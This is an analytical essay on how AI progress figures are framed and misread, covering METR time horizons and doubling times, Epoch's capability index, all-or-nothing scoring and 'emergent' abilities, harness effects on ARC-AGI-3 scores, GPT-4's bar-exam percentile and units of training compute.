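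Changing the tasks changes what the time horizon measures. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the horizons became 121 minutes for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026). On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 2.1 times GPT-5's. On the new suite, those ratios were 1.8 and 1.5, so the earlier step became the larger one. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap so much that neither suite gives strong evidence of which step was larger.

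### Doubling times and the fitting window

METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year, so small differences in d produce large differences in yearly growth. METR's revision gave doubling times for three periods, each ending with the newest models it had measured.

| Models included | Original suite | Yearly factor | Revised suite | Yearly factor |
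|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 197 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 | 89 days | 17 |

A writer can therefore report from METR's figures that horizons grow almost fourfold, sevenfold or seventeenfold a year. Each rate describes a different set of models. The long window gives the average rate since GPT-2, while the short one comes closer to the current rate but relies on fewer models. For the middle window on the revised suite, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 5 to 11 a year.

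The choice matters most when someone extends the line. Extending the three trends on the revised suite for one year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", contrasts the new pace with an older one of 3.3 times a year. A tenfold yearly rise means doubling every 110 days, which is between METR's figures for the two shorter windows. The older factor depends on rounding. Doubling every 196 days gives 3.6 times a year, but METR describes 196 days as seven months, and seven calendar months are about 213 days, which gives 3.3.

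Writers can also confuse the periods that different doubling times cover. When METR published an update in November 2026, Newsroom America wrote in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the original plot had shown a doubling every four months. The original paper's main result was a doubling every seven months, with a possible acceleration since 2024.

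Even with an agreed window, the data do not settle the shape of the trend. The forum reanalysis fitted four shapes to the revised data, including steady exponential growth and growth that itself accelerates, and found that they described past models about equally well. The average forecast date for a model first reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 under steady growth and November 2027 under one accelerating shape. For a 125-year horizon, the averages were July 2032 and December 2029. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would fit some of the shapes poorly, but the reanalysis's author then added the older models and still found little difference in fit.

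### The limits of the task suite

METR's figures are least certain for the newest models, which attract the most attention. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January clarifications say it is unclear whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them.

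In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on its methods of analysis, after correcting a fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, its main focus, then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks reduced that to 7 hours 11 minutes. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by another 25% to 40%, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Most of these results are within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

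As a check, METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make its slope gentler, which moves the 50% point to a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles. Results on tasks far from the headline length can therefore change the headline figure.

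By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 update, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff also scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed, and found none of them useful.

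### How Epoch fits its index

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch combines their scores with the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Benchmarks that share some models link the rest, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents.

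With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Epoch chooses the scale's zero and unit, and rescaling changed GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150 without any change in the model.

Epoch's formula is nearly the same as METR's, with C in place of log h and D in place of log t, so C behaves like the logarithm of a horizon. If C rises by the same amount every year, the matching horizon is multiplied by a constant factor, and the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential curve describe the same progress. The main difference is that METR gets a task's difficulty from the time people need, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

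The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR measured, about five points on Epoch's index corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 2.8 times a year. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, that corresponds to roughly 14 points a year on Epoch's index.

The conversion shows that percentage differences between ECI scores mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score is 1.2% higher, but by Naam's rule a two-point gap corresponds to an 80% horizon about 1.3 times as long. The choice of benchmarks can also reverse the order. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

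### Whether capability has an interval scale

Claims that AI capability is accelerating or levelling off require at least an interval scale of capability, and critics argue that there is none. They grant that a model with a higher test score is probably more capable, but they see no reason to think that the size of the gap between two scores shows how far apart the models are in capability.

In the ECI, the logistic curve determines which gains count as equal, so a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts the same as one from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently, though the critics accept that this would probably not change the broad trend. They are more concerned that Epoch assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, except for shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of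 the models.

The benchmarks also change, because designers build new ones to distinguish between the models available at the time. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were introducing models trained to reason. If the new tests separate these models more sharply, steady progress could look like an acceleration. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short software tasks to longer ones. The critics therefore suspect that both charts show faster progress since 2024 partly because they share a flaw, though they say the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

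Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, so "twice as long" has a clear meaning. The critics use 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If "twice as long" meant "twice as capable", this single update (426 minutes) would oddly count as a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). On a log axis, the increase is a little over one doubling.

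The critics suggest that the exponential trend may reflect something about people more than about AI. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs seems to grow by multiples, and a more able person finishes in a fraction of the time a less able one needs. If so, a steady gain in AI ability would appear as exponential growth when measured in human hours. A METR author replied in a forum discussion that this relationship makes human time informative. A complex task often consists of several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, involves driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time a task takes should grow exponentially with its complexity.

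The same author agreed that an assistant with twice the time horizon wouldn't necessarily seem twice as good. It might need help half as often, but helping it would take longer each time because it had produced more work and failed in a more complicated way. The author guessed that the user might work only about 1.2 times as fast on long tasks.

The reply justifies using hours to answer questions about task length. An employer who wants to know whether an AI model can take over a four-hour programming task doesn't need a scale of general capability. But the reply doesn't show that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in capability. Claims that capability itself is accelerating, and not just task length, depend on that assumption.

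A safety commitment may now depend on a claim about the rate of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, according to Naam, that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 and presents the result as two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) Anthropic has used the same phrase for a threshold, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it is reached. The threshold covers only a speed-up caused by AI, and METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up it estimated to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

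Comparing two slopes doesn't require the index to have a true zero, but it does require a point near the top to represent as much improvement as a point lower down. The comparison also looks different in other units. If time horizons had been doubling three times a year, they would have grown eightfold a year, and 1.9 times as many doublings would make them grow about 52-fold. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

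### How people have read the chart

Neither METR nor its critics cite any experiment that tested how readers understand the time-horizon chart. The evidence consists of misreadings that researchers and journalists have noticed. It shows that misreadings occur, but not how common they are or whether a different axis would prevent them.

METR's own staff have complained of such misreadings. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph". The magazine titled its article "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's January clarifications begin by explaining that the horizon measures how much human work a task represents, not how long an AI model can work independently. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

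Another common mistake is to apply the software result to tasks in general. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, introduced the original chart as showing "the length of tasks AI can do over time" and wrote that, projected forward, the trend appeared to reach artificial general intelligence by 2028. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, blamed social media posts for this mistake, since the paper made no claim about tasks in general. He also suspected that developers had been adding training data aimed at software benchmarks, so progress elsewhere could look quite different.

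METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so visual computer use would trail software by a few years if the growth rates are the same. The gap matters much more to someone who wants to know what a model can do today.

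Transformer's *Against the METR graph* focuses on how tidy the tasks are. METR's original paper rated its tasks for features that make real work messy, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. The article argues that this should have been METR's main result. This is a fair objection to reading the horizon as a measure of everyday work, but a low success rate at one point in time doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slower.

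Naam tries to show that AI progress on real tasks is slower than the benchmarks suggest, using data OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the company's figure upwards, and 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

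Part of that gap arises because METR bases task length on the time taken by skilled people who are new to a project. Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even with the full factor of ten, gaps of about three and four times would remain. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, because a constant difference in human speed would not affect the doubling time. However, the data showing slower growth cover only a few months at one company.

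The success rate also matters more to some users than to others. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* pointed out that a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time can be transformative for researchers who check every result and discard the failures. It would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The reader said that kind of use needs 95% to 99.9% reliability. METR publishes no horizon for that range.

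## Benchmark and exam results: scoring rules, test set-ups and comparison groups

METR and Epoch AI both start from scores on individual tests. Those scores depend on what testers count as a correct answer and which harness (the software around a model during a test) they use. Whoever reports a score then chooses which earlier model and which group of people to compare it with.

Changing any of these choices does more than restate the same result. Changing the harness requires running the test again, and changing the earlier model or the human group requires other results. Changing the scoring rule comes closest to a restatement, because a tester can apply two rules to the same answers, but a reader who sees only one score usually can't work out the other.

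### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities. Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* defines these as abilities that small models lack and large models have. On a chart, the score stays near zero as models grow and then rises steeply. Such jumps worry safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning.

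*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
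|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer has ten independent steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer on average, but lifts the all-or-nothing score only from about 0.1% to 11%. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error on average and lifts the score from 35% to 90%.

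The full argument links p to the size of the model. Researchers have found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and an answer of L tokens (digits or pieces of words), Schaeffer and colleagues write

accuracy ≈ p^L, where p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so p approaches 1 as N increases. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate. Accuracy stays low for longer before it climbs, especially for long answers.

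Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.50 chance of getting each of ten steps right gets, on average, one answer in 1,024 fully right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. The chart would then show no ability, even though the model has a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules.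 One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option most probable.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real, which the paper doesn't rule out. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On four exam and mathematics benchmarks, all three models scored no better than guessing until their average prediction error fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On two of the benchmarks, Du and colleagues found the same threshold in the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually even while a model still picks a wrong one. However, they plotted performance against prediction error, whereas the original claims were based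 on plots against model size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides similar evidence from repeated training. It examines models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. This shows that learning can be close to all-or-nothing, although the comparison is between training runs rather than between small and large models.

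*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks where it still finds jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergent, even though the last model scores more than four times as high as the one before it. This objection applies less to the 92% figure, which comes from abilities that a researcher labelled by hand.

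A jump produced by the scoring rule may still be what matters. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit won't reach the right account. For users with these tasks, the rise from 35% to 90% is the real improvement, and the step-by-step score understates it. Smooth scores are better for forecasting, but only if someone can convert them into the chance of full success. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain when that chance will jump.

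Per-step accuracy is hard to convert into the share of fully correct answers because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If mistakes fell at random, a model that gets 90% of steps right on ten-step tasks would get about 35% of its answers fully correct. With the same per-step accuracy, that share would be zero if the model made exactly one mistake in every answer, and 90% if it got every step wrong in a tenth of its answers and made no mistakes in the rest.

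OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI models operate a computer, leaves the same gap. It consists of 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The first version gave only a pass or a fail, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced partial credit. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method of self-improvement, gives the formulas for both kinds of score. If task i earns a credit sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

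partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a partial score of 72.6%. The model's full-completion score could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. Someone who reads 72.6% as the share of tasks Astra finished is therefore probably overestimating that share, and nobody can say by how much without the results for each task. If one model's full-completion score is lower than another's partial score, we can't tell from those scores which model is better.

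OpenAI's figure also covers only the tasks that work without internet access. There are 82 of these in the version that *RSIAgent* used. One had no valid score because its set-up failed, and the researchers counted it as zero, which lowers the average by up to 1.2 points. By comparison, OpenAI puts Astra 2.4 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. On the day of Astra's release, the ARC Prize Foundation published a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, which the foundation designed to test how efficiently a model learns something new. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the percentage of games solved.

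The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between actions. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

OpenAI had argued for such a change two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,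 and it produced about a sixth as much text.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote stating that Astra had run on OpenAI's own harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW reported that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

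ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between providers. On that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a ratio of eight and a gap of 55 percentage points. OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which raises the ratio to almost 13 and the gap to 92 points. It would also be fair to compare the two models when each uses its provider's memory features, but OpenAI's July post gives Sol's improved score only for the public games, and Astra's 99.9% comes from a semi-private set.

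TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness alone. Similar features tripled Sol's score on the public games, but only to 38.3%, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% probably comes from the model. But the harness does change what the test shows about the model. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
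|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Someone who saw results from only one harness would draw the wrong conclusion about whether Astra needs a lot of reasoning to solve these games.

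Each harness suits a different question. OpenAI recommends evaluating models with the settings its products use, which makes sense for customers who want to know what those products can do. ARC Prize wants to know what models can do through the same minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage without a developer's special features. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

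### GPT-5 as a leap and as a disappointment

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the size of the improvement also depended on which earlier model was the baseline. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4 and 2 points above o3-pro, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. By Naam's conversion to METR's 80% horizon, the first gap corresponds to tasks about 28 times as long and the second to tasks 1.3 times as long.

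These gaps imply similar rates of progress once we divide them by the time they cover. The 24-point gap covers the 29 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is about 10 points a year. The 2-point gap covers two months, which is 12 points a year. The second rate is very uncertain, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If GPT-5's interval is about as wide, a difference of 2 points could easily be noise.

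The name "GPT-5" invited comparison with GPT-4, but users had already seen many models in between. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from launch day, lists 4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and others, and describes a move from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry. If OpenAI had not released any of these models, the same GPT-5 would have appeared as a single 24-point jump. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, also presented the GPT-5 models as successors to its more recent ones.

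Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5* compared the model with its competitors. He noted that GPT-5 scored about the same as Google's and xAI's models on a set of doctoral-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two ARC-AGI tests. His subtitle calls it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Both can be true, because people who had used only the free version of ChatGPT were upgrading from a weaker model than subscribers who already had o3.

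Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejects the conclusion that progress had stalled and attributes that conclusion to people's expectations. It argues in part that GPT-4 had been a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which was of little use except as a proof of concept. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it measured each step on the benchmarks prominent at the time, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

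The commentary shows which comparisons people made, but not whether those comparisons caused the disappointment. Some critics may have been reacting to OpenAI's publicity or to their own experience with the model.

### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, a half multiple-choice, half written test that many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

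Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found no official source for GPT-4's reported percentile, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The most likely source was an unofficial conversion chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score lower. The median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank among other groups of candidates.

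| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The rank among candidates who passed follows from the row above it and the share who failed. Of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 outscored about 62. On Martínez's estimates, 31 of those 62 scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69 who passed, of whom GPT-4 outscored 31, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is the figure its own table gives for a score of 300.)

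The ranks for first-time candidates are less certain than the July rank, which comes from a published chart. Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate their spread from the pass rate in New York. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion. But removing weaker candidates from the group must lower the model's rank, whatever his exact assumptions.

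The same gain in score can also look larger or smaller depending on the comparison group. Going from 290 to 300 moves a candidate from the 85th to the 90th percentile among February candidates, but from the 31st to the 48th among those who passed, because a larger share of them score in that range. Percentiles only rank performances, so a difference of five percentile points is a poor measure of how far apart two performances are.

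GPT-4's score also depended on the instructions it was given. Martínez asked it the multiple-choice questions with one plain sentence of instruction and then with worked examples, and its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%. That moved it from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July candidates. This rise of 25 percentile points is larger than the 17-point gap between its percentile among July candidates and its percentile among those who passed.

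He also doubted the score for the written half. The original graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide and no training in grading bar exams. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile on the written half among people who passed. It would still have passed the exam, since its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the claim that it passed is much more certain than any claim about its rank.

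The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. People who passed are the best group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, at least on exam questions, while all July candidates are the natural group for a claim about "test takers". February candidates suit neither purpose. GPT-4 ranks far above GPT-3.5 in every group, though. Among first-time candidates, for example, GPT-3.5 is at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 is at the 62nd.

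### The average person and the whole panel

Benchmarks often come with a human score, which can describe either a typical person or the combined results of a group. On ARC-AGI-2, human testers averaged 60%, but every task was solved by at least two people. A model that scores 80% is therefore well above the average tester but below the group's combined score of 100%.

Both figures can be right because different people solve different tasks. Suppose five people each solve three of five tasks, and each task is solved by three of them. Everyone scores 60%, but the group solves every task. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which is far above the human average, but at least two people solved each of the tasks it missed.

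ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the environments in ARC-AGI-3, which presumably means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol's 38.3% on those games looks very low compared with 100% but fairly close to 48%. The human score also depends on which people are counted. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. Leaving out those who failed makes the standard harder to meet, much as leaving out failed candidates did for the bar exam.

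Testers can also produce a panel score for a model by giving it several attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It would be fair to compare the four-attempt figure with what several people can solve between them, but comparing it with one person's single attempt would favour the model.

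### Judging a score without a comparison

The best-known evidence that comparisons change how people judge a number comes from the psychologist Christopher Hsee's studies of evaluability, or how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. In a 1996 experiment, he asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

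Hsee's explanation is that few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number affects them only when they can compare it with another, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Most benchmark scores are also hard to judge on their own. Someone who has never heard of ARC-AGI-3 can't tell whether 62.7% is good, so their judgement is likely to depend heavily on whether the figure beside it is 7.8% or 99.9%.

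A percentile includes its own comparison, which may help explain why the bar exam result became so famous. But readers can interpret it only if they know who is in the comparison group. "The top 10% of test takers" sounds like a comparison with ordinary candidates, or even with practising lawyers, and few readers would guess that most of the group had failed before.

This application to AI is an inference from shopping decisions. No experiment seems to have shown people the same AI score alongside different human groups, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether people themselves judge a model's answers as all-or-nothing. Readers could reasonably be more impressed by "90th percentile" than by "45th percentile", but they would be wrong to conclude from the first that GPT-4 had outscored most lawyers. Martínez estimated that more than half of the first-time candidates who passed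 did better.

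## Training compute, prices and energy: the size of the unit

Test scores stop at 100%, but the computation, money and energy used for AI have no upper limit. The figures range so widely that writers have to choose a convenient unit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. The same comparison looks quite different in other units.

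| Unit | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion) | 20 | 500 | 480 |
| Petaflop/s-days | about 231,000 | about 5.8 million | about 5.6 million |
| Powers of ten | 25.3 | 26.7 | 1.4 orders of magnitude |
| Powers of two | 84.0 | 88.7 | 4.6 doublings |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Every row restates the same two estimates, and Grok 4's figure is 25 times GPT-4's in any unit that counts operations. Calculating a growth rate also requires the release dates, which were 28 months apart. The result is one doubling every six months, or about fourfold growth a year.

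### Thresholds written as exponents

Two laws use training compute to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exponents differ by only 4%, but the Californian threshold is ten times the European one. GPT-4's training compute was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one, while Grok 4's was 50 times the European threshold and 5 times the Californian one.

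The midpoint between the exponents is 10²⁵·⁵, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only about a quarter of the way from one threshold to the other. Readers who miss this make the same mistake as the students who misread the midpoint of a log axis. Exponents also make errors look small. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 were three times too high, correcting it would lower the exponent by only about 0.5 but would put the model below the European threshold.

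Some forecasters measure progress itself in orders of magnitude. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", which adjusts computation for better algorithms, to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. That range runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold, although three and six differ only by a factor of two. He also expected a similar number of orders of magnitude to bring a similar jump in ability, which assumes an interval scale of capability as well as a forecast of compute.

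### Smaller units and bigger numbers

People tend to think a difference is larger when a smaller unit makes the numbers bigger. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, call this the unit effect. In one of the five studies that Pandelaere summarises, participants chose between home cinema systems. The most expensive system cost €50 more than the cheapest, and its quality rating was either 0.5 points higher on a 10-point scale or 50 points higher on a 1,000-point scale. It was chosen by 16% of participants who saw the 10-point scale and about 45% of those who saw the 1,000-point scale. In another study, students were more likely to take an apple instead of a candy bar when they saw the energy content in kilojoules (247 against 1,029) than in kilocalories (59 against 246).

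Pandelaere attributes the effect to people focusing on the number and forgetting that the unit could have been different. In a further study that supports this, participants were more willing to pay for a delivery that came "31 days" sooner than "one month" sooner, but the difference disappeared if they had just been reminded of the alternative units by judging other periods in both days and months. However, Pandelaere notes that the studies don't show which decision people make after a reminder.

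Later experiments produced more consistent results for money than for time. In *Framing attributes in similarity judgments and intertemporal choices*, Stevens, Goh and Cully (2021) asked people whether pairs of amounts or delays were similar. They also had people make hypothetical choices, such as between 11 dollars in 7 days and 13 dollars in 14 days. Some participants saw the amounts in cents, or the delays in weeks.

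| Participants | Units compared | Pairs judged similar | Chose the larger, later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 students | cents; dollars | 44%; 57% | 44%; 29% |
| 98 students | cents; dollars | 38%; 55% | 49%; 33% |
| 172 students | days; weeks | 40%; 60% | 29%; 38% |
| 92 students | days; weeks | 35%; 50% | 34%; 38% |
| 128 online workers | days; weeks | 55%; 60% | 48%; 55% |

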